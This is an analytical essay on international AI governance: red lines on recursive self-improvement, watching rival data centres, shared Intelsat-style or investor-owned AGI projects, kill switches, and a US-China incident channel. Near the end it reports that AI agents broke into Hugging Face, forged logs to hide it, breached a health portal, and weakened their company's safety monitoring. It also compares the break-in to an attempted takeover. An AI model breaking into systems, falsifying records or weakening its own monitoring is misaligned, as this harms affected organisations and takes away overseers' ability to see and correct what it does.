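Full autonomy may be the wrong thing to look for. Suppose people do a fraction *h* of the research, and AI does the rest almost instantly. Work then proceeds up to 1/*h* times as fast, which is 10 times if people do 10 percent and 50 times if they do 2 percent. Shortages of compute would reduce the gain, but a project might still fit a decade of progress into a year and truthfully deny that it had started a recursion. A limit on the speedup would close this loophole, but even insiders find speedup hard to measure. In a poll of 130 Anthropic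 researchers, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output fourfold, and the company thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

Rivals also learn less from product launches than they used to. The public first heard of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in March 2026, when a badly configured website exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agent work and producing data. In November, Axios drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more capable than the public ones, as summarised in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier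 models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

A company that kept its best models for internal use would be using them where recursive self-improvement would begin and where foreign governments can see least. But two dozen people talked to a reporter, so American laboratories are not very good at keeping secrets, and China could probably learn a fair amount about them from such leaks. It is less clear that the United States could learn as much about a secret Chinese project.

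### Weeks or years

How much the late line matters depends on how long a recursion would take to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a fast takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that a system that discovered fundamental improvements to its own algorithms could become superintelligent within weeks.

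A slow recursion is plausible because research takes more than thinking. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists possible bottlenecks, including limited compute and the need to collect data from real-world experiments. Even a million automated researchers would have to wait for chips. But recursion could be fast if a few good ideas allowed much more efficient use of existing chips. Pachocki, who saw a sudden run of breakthroughs in mathematics, thinks something similar could happen in the initial training of models as soon as 2027.

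Forecasts of when automated research will arrive do not show how quickly it will progress. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Either milestone could arrive on schedule and be followed by two months of rapid progress or five years of slow progress.

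Suppose an intelligence service needs six weeks to notice and confirm a recursion, and its government needs another four to decide and act. A recursion that lasted nine months would leave ample time, but one that lasted two months would be over before the government acted. A government that can't tell which it faces has to plan for the short one. It could draw the line earlier or attack on weaker evidence.

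### Watching without permission

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it highly feasible to spot the construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants by satellite. Infrared images can show whether a data centre is running, because constant cooling keeps its temperature steady. However, satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and may confuse it with other industrial buildings.

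Other methods can fill some of the gaps. Data centres need many specialised parts, so supplier records could reveal a hidden one, as could news reports and social media posts. *How to Catch a GPU* also discusses power use, network traffic typical of large training runs, and the vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions of the equipment. Sensors for these emissions can help confirm that a suspect site is a data centre, especially if it is underground, but they are not useful for searching a whole country. An owner could hide a data centre's power use by generating electricity on site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that analysts would struggle to find a site that was well hidden, for example underwater, and had strong operational security.

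Observing a data centre may reveal little about the work inside. In August 2026, OpenAI put strict limits on experiments with Astra, its strongest model, after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. But researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. A foreign analyst monitoring the total number of chips in use would have seen almost no change.

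To learn more, a state needs spies, stolen files or the owner's consent to inspections. Arnold thinks espionage would put the standoff at risk. A state could use the same access to track a rival's progress and to copy its work, and a bungled operation could cause a crisis, as some did in the Cold War. There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites. He expects China to find spying easier than the United States will because security at American companies is so lax, though Chinese companies give away some information by publishing their models.

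### Missed crossings and false alarms

Arnold worries about two opposite errors. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China is pulling far ahead in AI. American sabotage could then start a needless conflict. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China might reach superintelligence before anyone responded.

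False alarms may outnumber real ones if few projects cross the line. Suppose a state watches 20 rival projects, one of which has crossed. Its intelligence services catch 80 percent of real crossings and wrongly flag 10 percent of the other projects. On average, they will raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so only about 30 percent of alarms (0.8/2.7) will be correct. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging at least one innocent project is 86 percent.

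If a second independent check of equal quality also raises the alarm, the chance that the project has crossed the line rises to 77 percent. But a state that waits for both alarms before acting will miss 36 percent of real crossings instead of 20 percent. The checks also may not be independent. Arnold expects states to spread false information about their progress, and one good deception could fool both checks.

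Leaders might reasonably attack even when they know most alarms are false. If they think missing a real crossing would be ten times as bad as attacking an innocent project, and that an attack would work, they should attack whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent. An alarm that is right 30 percent of the time easily meets that standard. Arnold fears that each side will understand this about the other and feel pressure to strike first, though a race without MAIM would create the same pressure.

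A more visible red line would reduce the error that causes much of the pressure. If it prohibited very large data centres, analysts might catch 95 percent of violations and wrongly flag only 1 percent of other projects, so an alarm would be right about 83 percent of the time. Leaders would also have longer to check an alarm, because building a data centre takes much longer than changing software.

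### Whether a vague line can work

Hendrycks and Khoja defend imprecise red lines by noting that the law often relies on deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" and still influences behaviour. They reject "AGI" as too empty a threshold, but would start with a somewhat vague line, such as a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation of AI without human help, and let governments clarify it through regular talks.

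Vagueness helps against salami slicing because any further step might provoke a response, whereas a rival can safely go right up to an exact line. The comparison with law is less convincing. "Reasonable" works partly because a court can settle disputed cases and both parties have to accept its ruling, but Washington and Beijing would each judge for themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja's other example, the uncertain American response to a cyberattack on the power grid, involves an act that everyone would notice. With a recursion, the state that has to respond may also be unsure whether anything has happened.

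Better transparency would reduce that second uncertainty. But Abecassis objects that the threat is circular, because it needs the transparency it is meant to win, and this objection is strongest for a recursion, the hardest red line to detect. The only solution he sees is to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI until the rival agrees to inspections. This would be an apparently unprecedented kind of blackmail, and a state that gave in would have good reason to show the inspectors as little as possible.

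The problem is less severe if the first line is one that spies and satellites can already monitor. A state could threaten to respond to unusually large new data centres, but offer to tolerate them if it could inspect the research inside. Hendrycks and Khoja order the steps differently. Their first line is a recursion, and transparency later supports lines drawn at earlier stages of AI development. Starting with data centres would make the threat easier to enforce, but the threat would also cover buildings that both countries want for ordinary business and whose owners may have no plans for a recursion.

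## Sharing one project among states or shareholders

A state that owns part of the leading AI project has less reason to sabotage it. If its own staff work on the project, it also doesn't have to guess from satellite images what the project is doing. Supporters of shared projects hope to gain these advantages while keeping the main benefit of single-actor control, which is that nobody has to race if there is only one project at the frontier. Whether this works depends on details such as voting weights and the location of data centres.

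### The Baruch Plan and CERN

The United States first offered to share a dangerous technology in this way in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system of control was working.

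The order of these steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons, and it wanted the Americans to disarm first. It also expected America's friends to outvote it in the new authority and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

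CERN, the physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in 1954, does research that is much easier to share. Each member has one vote in its council, and its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. If a laboratory published everything it learned about building AGI, others could use the results to build it too. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) adds that a "CERN for AGI" would need huge sums from governments and might not keep up with companies. It would also be hard to keep spies out of an international staff. The project would not end the race by itself, because companies and national projects could continue unless the member states banned them.

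### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat, which ran a worldwide network of communications satellites, is a closer precedent because satellites had both commercial and strategic value. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

The United States could have built the satellite network alone. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, was already planning one, but most of its traffic went to Europe and it had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The US government wanted to reach those countries before they turned to the Soviet Union, and a jointly owned system made better propaganda than an American monopoly. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, to set up a global system with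 other nations.

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements two years later. The Americans had kept the talks out of the UN because they feared that the Soviet Union would stall and developing countries would want one vote per country. Members of Intelsat invested capital, paid for the service they used, and received a return on their investment. They had free access to the inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

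Votes depended on a country's expected use of the network. The estimates counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres as well as international ones, which helped a country that included Hawaii and Guam. MacAskill and Hadshar put the initial American share at 60.1 percent. Newcomers would reduce every founder's share in proportion but could never hold more than 17 percent between them, so the United States would always keep a majority, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. (The arithmetic fits a starting share of 61 percent better, since 83 percent of 61 is 50.6, while 83 percent of 60.1 is just under half.)

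No decision could pass without the United States, but it needed another 12.5 percent of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so some Europeans had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the requirement for certain decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 percent. The United States could then pass them with the three non-European allies alone, so the Europeans could only delay them. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

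The United States benefited from the Intelsat arrangement. It got the geostationary satellites its armed forces preferred, and the network covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

In return, the United States shared technology and promised to negotiate permanent agreements later, by which time everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk. Those agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system, took management away from COMSAT after a transition that lasted until 1979, and made it easier for countries to start regional systems. Intelsat later lost business to regional systems and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

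The Europeans could accept a poor deal in 1964 because they expected to get a better one later. A country that leads in AGI might find its lead growing, and MacAskill and Hadshar concede that it may then be less willing to trade away its future influence. The Soviet Union also had little reason to mind being outside Intelsat. Exclusion from a telephone network did not threaten its survival, and most of its long-distance communication was domestic. Its own system, Intersputnik, began only in 1971 and stayed small.

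### An Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill based a draft treaty on the precedent. He supports the idea only tentatively and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secrets. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the chip industry depends on what they supply. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to chipmaking, to improve the chance that China will join. China and Taiwan could both become ordinary members, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

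The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. The organisation would reserve 10 percent for all countries "in good standing", dividing half of it equally among them and half by population. It would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) without the organisation's permission. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The shared project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI, which MacAskill accepts because he wants the project to be far enough ahead to slow down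 or pause at the most dangerous stages.

The United States would get money, foreign researchers and priority access to scarce chips. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the other founders would pay $150 billion of that if they contributed in proportion to their shares. Allies could also put pressure on the United States by refusing to supply chipmaking equipment, closing their markets to American AI, or starting their own joint project, as European countries did with Airbus. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would act very differently if they believed AGI was close and that they might lose all their power to whoever built it.

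A non-member that stayed below the training limit and attacked nobody would be in good standing. It would get a share of the profits, access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

### Counting one vote

Suppose the organisation has sold all its shares and must decide whether to deploy a new model. MacAskill's main proposal treats this as a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States has 52 percent of the votes, so it needs another 14.7 percentage points and the agreement of five other founders.

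If the other eight founders hold equal stakes, each has about 1.9 points. The United States and five allies would then have 61.4 percent and need another 5.3 points from other members to pass a major decision. All nine founders together have 67 percent, just enough to pass one without votes from anyone else. Any four founders, or the United States alone, can block a major decision.

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the second condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could then deploy the model against the wishes of every other founder if newer members with 14.7 points sided with it.

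Another problem is that some of the equity carries no votes. Companies get none, and the treaty mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would get no votes for the reserved shares either. If the organisation counts only voting shares, the American share of the vote depends on who has bought the rest of the equity.

| Shares that count | Points in total | US share of votes |
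|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52% |
| All but the reserve, with the rest sold to countries | 90 | 58% |
| Founders and the reserve, before any other sales | 77 | 68% |
| Founders only | 67 | 78% |

In the last two rows, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself. Under the draft treaty, it could deploy the model, loosen the rules about whom the AI should obey, or amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. MacAskill obviously does not intend this, and a fixed cap on American votes would solve it. But the mistake would do the most harm when the organisation had sold few shares and was making its earliest choices.

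All other decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has however the votes are counted. The treaty's list of major decisions omits starting a training run and leaves unclear whether using a model inside the project counts as deploying it. An intelligence recursion would begin with such internal use. The project's safety policy, which needs two-thirds of the votes, could cover both cases, but only if the other members thought to include them in time.

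### Dividing the weights

Votes matter little if one member can take the model for itself. MacAskill therefore suggests encrypting the weights and distributing parts of them among the founders, so that at least two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to decrypt the model. He suggests using a cryptographic method called Shamir's secret sharing.

The simplest version uses a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a secret number. Each of three people gets one other point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the number, but a single point is compatible with every possible number. A version that requires six people out of nine uses a curve that takes six points to determine. The members would probably split the decryption key this way rather than the weights, since the key is much smaller.

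Splitting the weights among the founders partly answers the complaint that a shared project would leak. Suppose each of the nine founders has an independent 10 percent risk of theft each year, like the companies in the earlier example. If every founder has a full copy of the weights, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a given year is 61 percent. If each founder instead holds one of nine parts and a thief needs six of them, the chance that enough parts are stolen that year is about 1 in 16,000.

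But a model has to be decrypted before it can run, at least on ordinary hardware. The project would run models in data centres in several countries, and a thief could steal a whole model from any of them. Ideas can't be divided up either. A researcher who learns a better training method can take it home, and it may matter more to a rival than last year's weights.

MacAskill and Hadshar would limit the security risk by keeping the founding group small and giving later members less access. Partners also have less reason to steal from a project that already gives them a share of the profits. These precautions are sensible, but a purely American project could have the same security budget and involve fewer governments. A shared project is probably no safer than an American one, though it is probably safer than the present situation, in which several companies guard their secrets separately and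 do not do it very well.

### Selling the project to the world

Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, companies would build AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including governments. These companies would have stronger internal oversight than ordinary ones and follow safety rules set by the host state, which would promise not to seize the companies. The model does not require a new international organisation, but countries could add treaties where they could agree.

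There might be several such companies or just one. In Bostrom's single-company example, the US government helps "AGI Corp" get ahead by restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. Foreign powers, including rivals, may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and two special classes carry 10 and 1,000 votes. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the special shares. This restriction would give governments a reason to sign the framework.

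He offers these numbers only to illustrate how far shareholders' voting power can differ from their financial stake. If one share in every thousand carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the owners of that 0.1 percent of shares could outvote all the other shareholders.

Under this model the US government could still vet staff, block products and stop the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. It would give up the options of nationalising AI, imposing special punitive taxes and forcing foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks this could happen much sooner than a treaty because it relies on existing company law and private money. He thinks the current situation roughly matches his model, so he is partly arguing against moving further away from it, for example by nationalising AI.

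The model can also make restraint easier between rivals. In the assurance game worked through earlier, a state should hold back if it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will too. If owning part of the rival's project cut a defeated state's loss from 100 to 80, the required confidence would fall to 24 percent. This assumes that a fifth of the shares would make up for a fifth of the loss, which is reasonable for lost income but not for lost independence.

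### What Anthropic's shareholders can decide

Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026 is the best available test of what shareholders would control. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, valuing it at $1.5 trillion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that it also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to buyers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

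Anthropic's ownership is fairly international. According to Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026), the company planned to offer shares in the United States, Australia, Canada, several EU countries, Japan, Switzerland and Britain. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had already taken part in a $13 billion funding round the year before, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025).

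Control is much less widely spread. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares:

- Class A, for the public, has one vote per share.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, which the seven founders control.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.
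- Class E gives other employees a vote on limited matters.
- Class N, for business partners, generally has no vote.

A majority of the seven founders directs the class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four people can therefore decide any general shareholder vote. Each founder also has a further 1.6 percent of the vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote the same way, they have about 61 percent of the vote.

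By the same figures, an investor who bought every share in the public offering would have only 6 or 7 percent of the general vote and no say over the trust's seats on the board. The trust can replace directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

A good argument for this structure is that if Anthropic delayed a profitable model for safety's sake, ordinary investors might object but would not have the votes to stop it. Bostrom also wants independent organisations with a mission to benefit humanity to hold a significant stake. The trust gives such a body real power, but no share of the profits. However, the flotation shares out some of the financial gains from AI but little control over it. A foreign government that bought shares to influence how Anthropic builds AGI would be as powerless as an investor who only wanted higher profits.

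### If the host state takes over

Shareholders cannot count on access to the technology either. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company switched both models off for everyone (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

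Anthropic complained that the order did not explain the security concern. In a statement quoted by Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. However good the reasons were, the episode is discouraging for foreign investors, because the government cut them off from the product without needing to own any shares and without breaking any of the promises that Bostrom wants it to make.

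American courts may offer some protection. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a national security risk and barred it as a supplier after the company refused to lift its limits on military use. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But a lawsuit that takes months would be little help if a recursion lasted only two months.

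Bostrom offers several replies to the fear that the US government would seize the company. Rich and influential Americans would own shares and would oppose a policy that made those shares worthless. The company could keep some data centres and weights abroad, where the US government could not easily reach them. Foreign governments could hold keys to a remote switch. Each would regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines.

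The switch seems the strongest of these. A government that wanted control could buy out the shareholders at a generous price, and most of them would have no financial reason to resist. Foreign governments that had bought shares for influence would lose that influence even if they were paid well. A switch, however, would put at risk what the government was trying to seize, unless American engineers could remove it first.

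MacAskill puts only half of the project's compute in the United States and gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches. If any one of them could use the switch alone, it would be a strong check on the United States but also a source of accidents. If each of nine governments had a 5 percent chance a year of misusing the switch or letting someone steal the code, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a given year would be 37 percent. Bostrom's rule avoids this because no government can stop anything alone. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept his version, and mentions a milder one in which each founder could destroy only the chips it owns.

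These devices work best before the project succeeds. A superintelligence might help its operators bypass the switches, or might make the chips abroad unnecessary.

### Shareholders and citizens

Most people will never own a meaningful number of AI shares, but Bostrom argues that the realistic alternatives are worse. An American government project would exclude the 95.8 percent of humanity who live elsewhere, even if it gave every American an equal say.

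He supports this with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Global wealth has a coefficient of about 0.89, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, so wide shareholding is slightly fairer by this measure.

The comparison works better for profits than for power. It counts all shares equally, however many votes they carry, and Anthropic's structure shows how much that number can vary. Many people would also own shares only through a fund that votes for them. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares such managers to elected representatives, but few savers choose a fund for how it votes, and people without savings can't choose one at all.

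Charities, pension funds and governments could buy shares on behalf of poorer people. MacAskill's reserve of 10 percent of the equity seems simpler because countries would not have to buy anything, though it is a small amount to divide among everyone. Neither design gives ordinary people in non-member countries much control. MacAskill calls his founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

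### How the project would look from Beijing

An Intelsat for AGI would keep more of the advantages of single-actor control than Open Global Investment would in its present form, which has several companies. The Intelsat project's members would stop racing one another, and the United States could order a pause by a simple majority. However, the project would decide on deployment more slowly and have more people and places to guard. Under the present form of Open Global Investment, each company would still fall behind if it stopped, even if the same investors owned them all. The single-company version would avoid that, but only if the US government used its power to hold back competitors while promising never to use that power against the winner.

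China, however, might find an Intelsat for AGI more threatening than an American project. The United States would still be in charge, but with more money, larger training runs and most of the world's essential chip suppliers on its side. If China stayed out and kept training frontier models, it would lose its AI trade with all the members. If it stopped training to remain in good standing, its share of the reserve would be about 0.9 percent of the equity.

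Joining would help China less than it seems. Even if China bought all 23 percent on sale, it could not block a major decision that the nine founders agreed on. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for much the same reason. China would have some protection if four founders were unwilling to support an aggressive use of the AI, but it would have to trust American allies to withhold their support.

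Under Open Global Investment, China could buy a larger stake, up to 20 percent in Bostrom's example, without joining an American alliance. At the offering price, a 20 percent stake in Anthropic would cost about $300 billion. But the US government would have to permit the purchase, and could still keep the best models to itself. Bostrom hopes that owning shares might make the projects of America's rivals a little smaller or less urgent, but he doesn't expect the rivals to abandon them.

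A shared project that reassured China would probably have to give it a veto. If the United States held 52 percent of the vote and China 34 percent, either could block any major decision, and the remaining 14 percent could go to everyone else. China would also want its own part of the decryption key and some of the data centres on its territory. MacAskill does not propose this because he presumes that the United States would not accept China even as a founding member.

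## Agreeing limits between rival projects

Rivals unwilling to share a project can still agree on rules for their separate ones. Under the mildest agreements, they promise to warn each other about accidents. Under the strictest, they put most of their chips under joint guard and let each member switch off a project that breaks the rules. By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed in principle to warn each other about accidents, but had explained little about how this would work.

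### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own account of the results. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed AI seventh. Under that item, the two countries would set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

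The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it contains the same two promises in almost the same words, but uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, though the Chinese ministry continued to use "AI".

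Neither government promised to limit anything. Trump had asked American companies a few weeks earlier not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that this was also China's position. Xi instead spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The two positions are closer than they sound, because either government can say that its own projects are already under human control.

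The Dialogue grew out of trade talks. Its first round took place in September as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The link to trade gives the AI talks an existing forum and a senior official who attends it, but it also exposes them to tariff disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

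### What happened in November

The Korea Times interpreted the promised November exchange as the leaders' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange took place on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of the Dialogue.

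Trump's public position shifted within a day. On 19 November, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, he told reporters in Washington that super intelligence "may be too super", and that he and Xi would therefore set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply. The two positions can be reconciled, since a president might reject global rules but accept rules agreed with one rival.

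Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that a human must always be involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This understanding covers far more than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also much looser, because an officer who takes one minute to approve a long list of targets chosen by a machine would count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

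The incident channel was still under development shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. In remarks published on 11 November, Bessent gave no start date and did not say how the two governments would handle alerts, but he said they planned to exchange methods for evaluating models and testing them before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). That exchange could be more useful than the alerts, because a shared way of testing is a first step toward any limit based on what a model can do.

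### What would count as an incident

The two governments haven't said which incidents they would report. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should quickly hear of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

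OpenAI's agents supplied some real cases in 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Another agent breached an Australian government health data portal. In October, OpenAI also described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The specialists' suggestions give different answers about which of these one government should report to the other:

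| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm | Unexpected behaviour during research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Australian health portal | No, because it was in a third country | Probably not | Depends on what the agent was doing |
| Weakened monitoring at OpenAI | No | No | Yes, if "research" covers routine internal work |
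| Accidental attack that shuts a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | Only if it began in research |

The harm test is the easiest to agree on, but it would exclude all three real cases. Paul Christiano would consider that a serious omission. He is a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he argued that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, he said, were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. If he is right, near misses are the most valuable incidents to report, because laboratories in the other country may be about to make the same mistake.

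Near misses are also the incidents a government would least like to report. A rival would learn a good deal about what American agents can do from an account of how 700 of them worked together to enter a company's systems and forge its logs. In a first alert, the government could leave out most of this detail, but it would have to identify the affected system and say whether the agent was still active and whether anyone had intended the attack. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

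Speed is another difficulty, because a hotline between Washington and Beijing can't carry a warning until a laboratory has reported the incident to its own government. As Triolo points out, each government first needs a domestic rule that makes its big AI companies report serious incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September.

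Neither government's text sets a penalty for keeping quiet. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a precedent for this omission. States negotiated it in 1986, after the Soviet Union had acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster only once Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Escaped software may leave no such trace, so a government that keeps quiet might go undetected more often.

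Even so, the channel would make silence more suspicious. Suppose an American agent damages a Chinese power company, and Beijing at first thinks it equally likely that the damage was deliberate or accidental. Suppose Washington would report 90 percent of accidents and would falsely report 30 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A report would then lower the chance that the damage was deliberate to 25 percent, while silence would raise it to about 88 percent. The channel could therefore calm a crisis when a laboratory knows what its agents have done, but make it worse when the laboratory has not noticed, because Washington would not know there was anything to report and Beijing would have good reason to take its silence as a sign of a deliberate attack.

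### Slowing down together

Coordinated pacing goes further than a notification agreement, which lets everyone keep building at full speed. Under coordinated pacing, each developer slows down in return for the same restraint from the others. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes how this began among American companies. In September, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back development that month and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure could justify recklessness.

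Two companies that slow down separately have less to negotiate than two that sign an agreement, but either can speed up again without breaking a promise. A formal agreement would be firmer, although competitors that jointly hold back their products might violate American antitrust law unless the government exempted them. An exemption seems unlikely while the president is asking companies not to slow down.

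Any promise to slow down also has to specify something an outsider can check. Release dates are the easiest to check but the least informative, since a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it for research. Training compute is a better measure, but an auditor could learn little from the total number of chips in use, as OpenAI's August limits on Astra showed. The auditor would also need records of what each large job was for, and it would help to know how much of the research was being done by AI agents.

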